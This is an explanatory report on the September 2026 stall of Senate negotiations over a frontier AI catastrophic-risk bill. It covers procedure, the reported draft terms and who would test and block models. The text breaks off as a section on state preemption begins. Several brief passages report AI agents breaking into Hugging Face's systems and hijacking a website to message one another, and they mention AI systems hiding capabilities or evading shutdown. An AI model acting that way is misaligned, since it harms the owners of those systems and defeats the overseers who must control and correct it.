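# Why the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune AI safety talks stalled before the 2026 election

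## Who was negotiating, and what stood between a draft and a vote?

In September 2026, US Senators Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota), Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) and John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) were negotiating a bill on the catastrophic risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These are risks of mass death or very large damage, for example if someone used an AI model to design a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill would have applied only to frontier models, the most capable of their time, which companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI build.

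*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10, citing unnamed sources, that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to Cruz and Klobuchar, who told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the midterm election on November 3. The senators had not published a draft. It is harder to establish why they stopped, partly because many of the people who described the talks did so anonymously.

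### The three senators

As Senate majority leader, Thune decided which bills reached the full Senate and when. He knew the subject from having chaired the Commerce Committee. In a June 2025 interview with Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, he argued against "a heavy hand of government" but said he hoped Congress would legislate on AI at some point. Shortly afterward, the Senate voted to strip a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Thune held roughly the same position in 2026, favoring a limited AI law.

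Cruz chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The chair sets the committee's agenda and calls its markups, the meetings at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. The committee also oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main tester of AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, the successor to the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, evaluates frontier models together with developers who take part voluntarily. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), filled in.

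Klobuchar held no office that let her schedule a markup or a floor vote. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, called her the top Democrat involved in the negotiations, but that was not a formal post. The ranking member on Commerce, meaning its senior member from the minority party, was Maria Cantwell of Washington, who was outside the talks. Klobuchar could bring Democratic support, which the bill would need later, and a history of writing legislation with both Republicans. She had written an AI bill with Thune in 2023 and had worked with Cruz on the Take It Down Act, a bill on fake explicit images of real people that became law in 2025. It is unclear how many Democrats would have followed her into a deal that Cantwell had not helped to write.

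### From a draft to a law

Any senator can introduce a bill without a co-sponsor or anyone's permission. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, did so on July 21, 2026 with the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing of frontier models before deployment. Lau and colleagues list no other sponsor. Klobuchar, Cruz or Thune could have introduced their own preferred text on any day the Senate sat in September.

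September ended without a joint bill because the three senators had not agreed on a text they would all sign. No Senate rule had stopped them from introducing one. Some of the explanations for the stall concern obstacles that apply only after introduction, such as a crowded calendar, a hostile House or a possible veto. These could still have contributed indirectly, by making one of the negotiators less willing to compromise or less inclined to hurry.

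After introduction, a bill normally goes to committee, where a simple majority is enough to advance it. In August, members of Cruz's committee approved a child safety bill called the SCREEN Act by 15 votes to 13, on party lines, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, though they would have to vote again to satisfy Senate rules on in-person attendance. Cruz could have moved a frontier AI bill without any Democratic votes if all the committee's Republicans had backed it. But in late September he made bipartisan agreement a condition. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. This was his judgment about which bills are worth a markup, not a requirement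 of the committee's rules, and it was probably sound given what comes next.

Next, the majority leader has to find floor time for the bill, and opponents can keep debate going unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, a step known as cloture. Republicans held fewer than 60 seats, so a bill with only Republican votes could not have reached cloture. The cloture vote comes two days after senators file the motion, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. In early August, Franklin Square Tech Weekly's industry newsletter *It's the Final Countdown* described a cryptocurrency bill at this stage. Thune wanted to force action on it, but the Senate was about to leave for its recess and nobody had yet filed for cloture.

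A bill can skip the queue in two ways. The Senate can pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Sponsors can also attach their bill to one Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization. That requires the cooperation of the people managing the larger bill, and a few determined opponents can often keep an item out.

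The House then has to pass the same text. It had its own frontier AI bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, so even a quick Senate vote might have led to a second negotiation. Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapse, and their sponsors have to start over. This Congress's term ends on January 3, 2027.

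Rozen reported on September 11 that the House planned to sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. That was too little time to turn an unpublished draft into law, but senators could still have published a bill and perhaps held a committee vote, leaving the Senate floor vote and the House for the lame-duck session. The talks produced neither a published bill nor a committee vote.

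### The earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill

Aides said the 2026 draft built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That bill was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 3312.

The bill instead sorted AI systems by their use, regardless of how capable the underlying model was. "High-impact" systems were those that made or largely replaced human decisions about a person's access to things like housing, jobs, credit or health care, in a way that put safety or legal rights at significant risk. A company deploying one would have to send the Commerce Department a transparency report beforehand and another every year. "Critical-impact" systems were those used, with similar risks, for collecting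 biometric data without consent, for running critical infrastructure such as power and water, or for criminal justice. The company would have to assess the risks of such a system at least 30 days before deployment, repeat the assessment at least every two years, and report the results.

Companies would also have had to certify that their own critical-impact systems met testing standards set by the Commerce Department. The department could fine violators up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater, and could ban a company that deliberately broke the law from deploying such systems. But the bill expressly denied the department the power to keep a critical-impact system from the public on the basis of the system's risk report. The part of the bill imposing these duties had no clause overriding state law.

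The 2026 negotiators took a different approach on both of those last points. Rozen's sources said they wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models and wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. So the aides' remark that the draft "built on" the earlier bill is weak evidence of what the draft contained. The earlier bill does show that Thune was willing to support mandatory reporting and fines for AI companies, but not that he and Klobuchar had ever agreed on the questions that were hard in 2026.

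The bill's history was not encouraging. Thune introduced it on November 15, 2023 with Klobuchar and four other members of the Commerce Committee, two from each party. One of them, Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker, praised it as a "light-touch framework" in the announcement from Senator John Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). The committee approved an amended version on July 31, 2024. In *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), Senator John Thune's office called on Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, to bring it to a vote "as soon as possible." Cantwell, who chaired the committee at the time, formally reported the bill to the Senate on December 18, sixteen days before the Congress ended.

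Accounts differ on who was to blame. In December 2024 Axios reported Schumer's complaint that Senate Republicans had walked away from AI legislation after winning the election. It also reported that Cruz and a few other Republicans had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Cantwell put it more mildly at a hearing in the spring of 2025, saying that a group of bills her committee had passed "kind of got stuck in the lame duck." She named the Thune–Klobuchar bill as one of them, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan reported for IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. None of these accounts mentions Cruz blocking that particular bill. They do show that a bipartisan AI bill could run out of time in a lame duck even with committee approval and a Republican leader as its main sponsor. Cruz was proposing to leave the next bill to a lame duck as well.

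### Cruz before September 2026

Cruz had moved further than Klobuchar or Thune to join the talks. In the summer of 2024, apparently at the markup where the Senate Commerce Committee approved Thune's bill, he attacked the idea of broad AI regulation. In remarks the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical." He accused AI companies of talking up those dangers to bring about regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. He wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted" and offered the Take It Down Act as the model. He did not mention Thune's bill by name, but he complained that many of the AI bills before the committee that day were not tailored to a real problem.

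Axios reported that Cruz tried at a markup to replace a bill authorizing the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's AI executive order and anything like it. No other senator supported the amendment. In 2025, as committee chair, he called standards a "code word for regulation" at the same hearing where Cantwell spoke. IAPP reported that he also promised to introduce a light-touch bill that would prevent "needless state over-regulation."

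Cruz's record is a reason to expect trouble over the bill's scope and strength, but not much of a reason to think he was negotiating in bad faith. He described the 2026 bill narrowly in public, writing on X that it would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." A law confined to weapons of mass destruction is arguably the kind of targeted measure he had asked for in 2024. A general duty on AI companies, or a government power to hold back their products, would be much harder to reconcile with what he had said.

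One date had already been missed. In June 2026 Cruz told Politico that he planned an AI markup for bills with "a real chance of passing into law," and that he would choose them based on where he could find "bipartisan agreement and consensus" (quoted in Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). By late July he was reportedly aiming for the 29th, but nothing was officially scheduled. The two chambers had 33 shared working days left in the year.

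The AI markup did not happen before the August recess. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. His August 5 agenda fits that reason. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026) lists five bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act and a chatbot bill Cruz co-wrote, but nothing on frontier models. Franklin Square Tech Weekly gave a slightly different account that same week, reporting that Cruz had confirmed the frontier AI markup would be delayed past the recess, while senators were still negotiating over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and what companies would have to do to reduce risks.

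Both accounts are second-hand, and they can both be true. A chairman with five child safety bills ready and an unfinished AI bill would naturally take up the child safety bills and talk about priorities. But if the newsletter is right, the negotiators were already stuck on the substance in early August, a month before the September rush and too early to blame on the last weeks of the campaign.

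## How did the talks go from near introduction to a standstill in September 2026?

Pressure to legislate grew while the Senate was in recess until September 14. Over the summer the public had learned of several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other people's computer systems. In one, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 4 Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to the Reuters account relayed in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). The night before the Reuters report, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a model more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned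 from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," as quoted by Gold. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly voiced similar fears at about the same time, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

These events made the bill more urgent, but it was already planned. On July 30, weeks before Coxon resigned, Klobuchar told a hearing that she and Thune would advance an AI risk bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. Gold wrote that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers and that the bill was already in the works. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, overstated Gold's account, citing Gold's sources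 as saying that the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

Judging by the bill's described scope, the incidents may even have made agreement harder, though none of the negotiators is reported to have said so. Cruz had described the bill as covering biological and nuclear threats, but the agents had broken into computer systems, so a senator who wanted a law to address the incidents would have wanted a broader one. In mid-September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, Solender reported.

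### September 10 and 11

Much of the public record of the next three weeks comes from the news outlet Semafor, particularly its reporters Ashley Gold and Burgess Everett. Early on Thursday, September 10, Gold reported that the bill was gaining momentum. Unnamed sources said that the senators might introduce it "as early as next week" and that no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Gold did not say how many sources there were or whom they worked for. This matters because AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on the draft text. People outside the three senators' offices therefore knew what was in it, and some may have had an interest in making it look nearly finished.

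Klobuchar and Cruz themselves promised less, and did not claim to have a deal or give a date. Klobuchar told Gold in a statement that she was working on a bipartisan agreement and that "we need to act now and not wait." Gold also quoted the X post in which Cruz said he was working with Klobuchar and Thune.

The date from the unnamed sources was also weaker evidence of progress than it seemed. "Next week" meant the week of September 14, the Senate's first week back, and Klobuchar had already said in July that the bill would move then. The sources may have had new reasons to expect the senators to meet that target, or they may have been repeating the six-week-old timetable.

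A day later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that disputes over how far the law should go pointed to "a rocky road ahead." Gold now called the bill "the most likely vehicle for action this year," a weaker claim than the sources had made on Thursday. The article cited a post on X by Cantwell, who wanted a stronger bill.

But Cantwell had posted her concerns on Wednesday, September 9, before Gold reported that the bill was gaining momentum, so her objection doesn't show that the talks deteriorated overnight. Gold's use of the word "reemerge" also suggests that the dispute was older.

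Rozen's September 11 report for Reuters is a better guide to where the talks stood. Rozen described the sources by role, among them two Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, and reported that every part of the proposal was still under negotiation, including how much power the government would have to stop a company from releasing a model. Thune's spokesperson declined to comment. Klobuchar said she was "continuing to work toward a bipartisan agreement," much as she had told Gold. September 11 was a Friday, so the senators would have had to settle the bill's central terms in a few days to introduce it the following week.

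### The Senate's first week back

Thune and Klobuchar spoke about the bill on Saturday night, September 12. On Monday, his first day back, Thune told reporters that he was working with Cruz to reintroduce it "hopefully soon," according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). He was firm that Congress should act ("Congress has a job to do") and said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me." But he was vaguer about timing than Klobuchar had been in July.

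Other reports early that week were still fairly hopeful about the schedule. On Monday, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the Senate talks could advance that week. But a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the negotiators were still debating how companies would have to prove they were taking reasonable precautions (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

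By Tuesday Thune sounded less sure. He told reporters that the bill was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get any traction "with everything going on right now," Roll Call reported. He could have meant the short calendar, President Trump's posts on Monday, which dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax, or something else. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup and added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote," citing the tight schedule and other priorities.

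Thune's remark is the most telling of the three because he was both a negotiator and the majority leader. Cruz was worried about whether the two parties could agree on the bill, while Thune seemed to be worried about whether enough other people would support it once they had. His own members showed little sign of that support. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, despite a week of alarming headlines.

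Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they would keep it in session past that week to work on AI. Even Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the House's frontier AI bill, did not ask for more time. He told Kight and colleagues that he did not know that "staying in more weeks in September" would be the catalyst for legislation.

On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut." They quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who said an AI bill would be impossible "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the lame duck." His prediction is weak evidence about what was happening among the three senators, because he was not one of the negotiators and was promoting an alternative. He planned to ask for unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring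 a "kill switch," a way for companies to shut down an AI system, and told Semafor that it seemed to be the only doable idea in the near term.

Gold's September 11 article was about whether senators could agree on how far to go. The September 16 article was about whether Congress had time to pass anything, and it had been fairly clear that it did not ever since Rozen counted the remaining weeks of session. The lack of time to pass a law does not explain why the three senators had no text to publish.

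### The standstill

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune produced no bill in the week of September 14 or the week after. Work on narrower ideas continued elsewhere in the Senate. On September 24, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a separate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. By September 28, when the Senate began its last week before the election, expectations were very low. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI-related step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

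Everett and Gold reported the standstill early the next morning. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed it and ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz put off any markup until the lame-duck session because there was no "bipartisan agreement," but said he wanted to move forward and added, "I'm frustrated by that." Everett and Gold wrote that it was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Nineteen days earlier, Gold's sources had thought they might do so within a week or so.

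This is the best-sourced of the Semafor reports, and it comes close to giving a cause. Cruz said the lack of agreement delayed the markup, but he did not say that the approaching election had prevented an agreement. He also had reasons to describe the delay this way, since a chairman who blames a lack of bipartisan agreement spreads the responsibility across both parties.

His phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that he and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text, or that they could not win over enough Democrats on his committee, whose senior Democrat wanted something stronger. In the second case, the three senators might have agreed among themselves and still had no bill that Cruz thought worth a markup.

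In June, Cruz had already made a bipartisan agreement a condition for his AI markup, and on September 15 he was still asking whether he would get one. By September 29 the condition had not changed, but there was no longer time for a markup before the election. Cruz was still talking about holding one in the lame-duck session.

The Senate still had time that week for bills that few senators opposed, but an AI safety bill was not one of them. *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Republicans had decided against starting the recess early and that the main result was a bipartisan package on college sports. A vote on data centers and energy costs failed on September 30. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while the Senate passed two of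 his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. The three negotiators had not yet produced a text, so they could not test how much opposition it would face.

### Were the senators ever close?

There is little evidence that a deal fell apart, although the Semafor headlines suggest this when read in order. In the public statements reporters quoted in September, no negotiator claimed to have an agreement or accused another of backing out of one. Klobuchar was still working toward an agreement on both September 10 and September 11. The questions Rozen found open on September 11 were broadly the ones Franklin Square Tech Weekly had listed in early August. Cantwell's complaint was public before the first optimistic report, and the hoped-for date in that report matched a schedule Klobuchar had announced in July.

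By September 10, a draft was far enough along for companies and advocacy groups to comment on it. Thune went from saying "hopefully soon" on a Monday to doubting the bill's traction on the Tuesday. That looks like a real loss of confidence, though one offhand answer to reporters is weak evidence. In October, the market news service Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If Punchbowl's sources were describing September, Gold's sources were less over-optimistic than they now appear.

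Most likely, the senators had a draft and a target date but had not agreed on the draft's hardest terms, and Gold's sources on September 10 mistook the target for a forecast. If so, the talks stalled because the senators ran out of time to settle disputes they already had in August, not because the talks reversed in September.

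## What would the draft have required, and who could have stopped a model?

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune published no text in September, so the public knows the draft's terms mainly from two Reuters reports by Rozen. The first appeared on September 11. The second, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), appeared on September 14 and added details about the powers the commerce secretary might get.

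Rozen identified the sources by role but did not say whom they worked for. A "Senate aide" could have worked for one of the three negotiators or for another senator who had commented on the bill, such as Cantwell. A lobbyist may have had a client with a stake in how the terms sounded.

| Reported term | Who described it to Reuters | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| The bill applies only to models with the most advanced capabilities | No source given | September 11 |
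| AI developers have a duty of care | Two Senate aides | September 11 |
| Developers must design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | One Senate aide | September 11 |
| The commerce secretary can request proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm | A Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks | September 14 |
| The commerce secretary can send government auditors to test products | The same aide and lobbyist | September 14 |
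| The government can block the release of certain models it deems unsafe | A Senate aide and a source familiar with the deliberations | September 11 |
| Federal courts have a role in any block, and a company can challenge one there | A Senate aide and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations | September 11 |

The duty of care is the best-sourced part of the draft, since aides described it for both reports. The information about the auditors comes from one aide and one lobbyist. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

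### How the terms fit together

The bill would have applied to models with "the most advanced capabilities," as Rozen put it. A statute would need a more exact definition, because developers have to know before a release whether the law applies to them. Anthropic had suggested one in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), if the developer also earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

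Thresholds like these are easy to apply, but they measure size and money rather than danger. A small company could train a modest model almost entirely on biology data, making it more dangerous than a general chatbot, and the law would not cover it. A definition based on what a model can do would cover that case, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied. Neither Reuters report indicates which kind of definition the senators preferred.

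A developer of a covered model would have had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The duty comes from negligence law, where courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt. Another 2026 Senate proposal, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, was closer to this after-the-fact approach. It would put a duty of care on AI developers and deployers and move AI regulation toward product liability, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

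Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. This may be why the negotiators were discussing powers the government could use before a company releases a model.

The draft would have let the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and also send government auditors to test the product directly. CAISI's testing was voluntary, so compulsory audits would have been a large change even if the government never blocked a model.

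The two reports describe the duty slightly differently. The aide quoted on September 11 spoke of preventing "catastrophic risks," while the September 14 report refers to reasonable steps to prevent "harm." Rozen may have used "harm" as shorthand, but in a statute the word would cover much more, including scams and bad medical advice. Rozen also did not report what would happen to a company that breached the duty. It might have faced a fine or lawsuits from victims, or the only sanction might have been a block on its model.

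The government's last resort was the power to block a release, which the company could fight in federal court.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer plans to release its new flagship model in three weeks, but testers conclude that the model could help someone with some biology training make a dangerous virus. Much would have depended on terms the senators had not settled.

The Commerce Department would know about the problem immediately if the testers were government auditors, but might not find out at all if they worked for the company, since neither report mentions a duty to hand over test results. The secretary could ask for proof of reasonable steps, but would need some reason to ask about this model in these three weeks. A law would close this gap if it required government testing of every covered model before release, but not if it only allowed the secretary to send auditors.

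Say the department does find out and asks for proof. The company answers that it removed dangerous material from the training data, trained the model to refuse suspicious requests, and added a filter that blocks most of the rest. The testers reply that they got past all of this in a few days. Whether the company has taken reasonable steps depends on what counts as "reasonable," which Rozen could not determine. The company probably passes if the word means doing what other leading developers do, but fails if it means getting the risk down to a low level, however hard that is.

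If the government wants to block the release, much depends on who has to go to court. In one version, the Commerce Department issues an order that takes effect, and the company sues to overturn it. The model stays off the market during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends the order. In another version, the department must first persuade a judge to issue an injunction stopping the release. The company can go ahead in three weeks unless the judge acts sooner, and if it publishes the model for anyone to download, a later ruling is nearly useless. Rozen wrote that companies would be able to "challenge that decision," which sounds more like the first version, but added in the same sentence that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

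The judge also needs a standard for deciding. US courts reviewing a federal agency's technical findings usually ask whether its conclusion was reasonable given the evidence, rather than redoing the science. Congress can tell them to do otherwise. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October that would do so, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the bill did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

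Under those rules, the government could block the model in the hypothetical case only if the judge believed its biologists over the company's. The company's draft shows that a bill can include a blocking power and still make it very hard to use, but it is not evidence of what the senators had written.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model as unsafe only if it would "imminently risk" death or injury to over 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A dangerous virus could easily kill more than 50 people, but a developer's lawyers would focus on the word "imminently." They could argue that nothing was imminent on the day of release, because somebody would still have to obtain the model, get hold of materials and spend months in a laboratory. They would probably lose that argument if the test were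 instead whether the model would give serious help to someone making a weapon.

A power to block a release might not apply if the testers find the problem a month after the model goes on sale. Some version of the senators' draft may have dealt with this, because Newsquawk, relaying Punchbowl, reported that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power." Blocking a release also does nothing about what a model does inside the company if staff are already running it before release.

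### How much power the government should have

Rozen reported this dispute directly in both articles. Rozen wrote in the September 11 report that negotiators "aim to give" the government a blocking power, so they had apparently accepted that it should have one and were arguing about its structure. Neither article identifies which senator wanted more power for the government and which wanted less.

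Cruz's record suggests that he wanted the draft to require less, and he would probably not have been eager to let a cabinet secretary hold back a company's main product. In September 2025 he released a "light-touch" framework and a bill that would let AI companies request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Earlier that year, IAPP's *A view from DC* described him as apparently opposed to interventions such as the certification regime in the Thune–Klobuchar bill.

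But Cruz and his Republican colleagues could apparently accept parts of the plan. On August 5 his committee unanimously approved its version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which included a duty of care (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *Kids Online Safety Act advances in US Senate with duty-of-care provision*). This suggests they were open to such a duty in principle, at least to protect children. Klobuchar had not always wanted a strong blocking power either, since her 2023 bill with Thune ruled out blocking a system over its risk report.

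The case for a strong power to stop a model is mostly about timing. A government that has to win in court first may win too late, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A few weeks' delay costs a company money, but a wrongly released model could, in the worst case, kill a great many people, so it makes sense to wait if testers are unsure.

There was also a serious argument for a weaker power, even if the danger is real. A commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could use a vague finding that a model is "unsafe" to punish a company the president dislikes or help a competitor. Hashim, who is very critical of Anthropic's draft, still describes it as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch." Repeated false alarms could also slow American developers while foreign ones carried on. Thune told reporters that Congress could set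 guardrails without harming the country's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race."

A temporary hold would answer part of both arguments. The department could block a release for, say, 30 days, and the developer could then release the model unless a court had extended the order. Neither of Rozen's reports mentions such a compromise. The senators would still have to decide what the department had to prove to get an extension.

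### Who should test the models

The evidence for a dispute about testing is weaker. Stan, in an article that credits Rozen for the bill's terms, wrote that "the fight is over who runs the safety tests." Rozen did not describe the talks that way, but did quote two senators on testing, only one of whom was a negotiator. Stan probably inferred the dispute from those quotes. Franklin Square Tech Weekly had listed mandatory safety testing among the unsettled issues in August, which lends the idea some support, though whether to require tests is a separate question from who should run them.

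Klobuchar wanted the law to require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models." Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, wanted scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories to test the most powerful models. These positions are compatible, because laboratory scientists are government experts. Both differ from the power Rozen described on September 14, which would let the commerce secretary send auditors but apparently not require it. Neither Reuters report includes Cruz's or Thune's view on who should do the testing.

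Other bills proposed different testers. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan would require independent safety audits. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department run the tests. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and that Congress "could codify some of" the results afterward.

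There is a strong argument for having government staff test models for biological and nuclear weapons risks. A tester has to know how to build a bomb to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. Government staff also do not depend on the developer for their next contract. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI raised this concern about the private evaluators in Anthropic's draft, who would need no license. Hashim quotes him as predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Licensing could reduce that problem but would not remove it.

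On the other side, the government might not be able to do the work well or quickly. CAISI had recently lost its director, and a developer knows its own model better than any visiting auditor. If the law makes a company wait for a government test, a shortage of testers in effect bans new models. That risk would have been a good reason for Cruz to prefer audits at the secretary's discretion, though no one reported that he gave it.

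Even supporters of government involvement could disagree about which department should be in charge. Trahan said that under her House bill the Commerce Department would handle AI safety "out in the open," instead of leaving it to national security agencies that work out of public view. Her point applies to Cantwell's proposal too, because the laboratories have the best weapons expertise and so would have to keep many of their findings secret. Committee jurisdiction may also explain why the Senate draft relied on the commerce secretary. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, but a different committee oversees the Energy Department, so bringing in the laboratories could have meant bringing in that committee's members.

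### Which risks should count

Cruz and Klobuchar described the bill differently in public. In his post on X, Cruz mentioned only "biological or nuclear threats." Klobuchar used much broader terms, telling Gold that she wanted "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems."

The gap was smaller than those quotations suggest. In her statement to Reuters a day later, Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models," which is much closer to Cruz's wording. Thune talked about putting guardrails around "more consequential threats." All three seem to have had a bill about extreme dangers in mind. The idea that they were fighting about scope is an inference from differences in their wording. In the public statements that Gold, Rozen and Roll Call quoted, no negotiator mentioned a disagreement about which risks to include.

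The inference is still reasonable, because many people wanted the law to cover dangers that Cruz had left out. Cantwell wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks as well as weapons. Quartz reported that Anthropic's June proposal had four categories: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. It did not list nuclear weapons separately. A House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the homeland security secretary shut down or slow a model. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, the bill's possible triggers include at least 10 deaths and $100 million in economic damage. They also include an AI system's attempts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, which could happen before anyone is hurt.

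One of Rozen's aides was asked about the risks on which the Senate draft would override state law, and gave examples that included someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If these were only examples, the draft's list of risks may have been longer than Cruz's post implied. But the aide was describing the state-law provision, and the duty of care could have had a different scope.

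Cruz's narrower list had practical advantages. Almost nobody in Congress wants AI models to help people build biological weapons, and specialists can test with some confidence whether a model could. "Loss of control" is much harder to define, and a regulator with a vague mandate could end up reviewing every new product. A short list would also have been easier to defend to Republicans who were wary of any AI regulation.

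But senators would have had trouble explaining to voters why their response to the summer's AI break-ins left out hacking. A model that escapes its developer's control could also do great damage in ways nobody had listed, which is an argument for defining catastrophe by the size of the harm, as Lieu and Moran partly did.

The length of the risk list would also have affected how much power each side could accept. Cruz might have tolerated a strong blocking power limited to models that help make weapons of mass destruction. Extending that power to cyberattacks and loss of control would have given the commerce secretary a say in nearly every major release, since the models that write software best also tend to be the most useful for hacking. If the three senators were trading these terms against one another, they could not have settled any of them separately, which would help explain why Rozen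 found all of them still unsettled on September 11. This is a guess about how they bargained, and none of the three has publicly described the talks in enough detail to test it.

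## Why was overriding state AI laws so hard to settle?

The draft's restriction on the states is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had been fighting over preemption of state AI laws since spring 2025.

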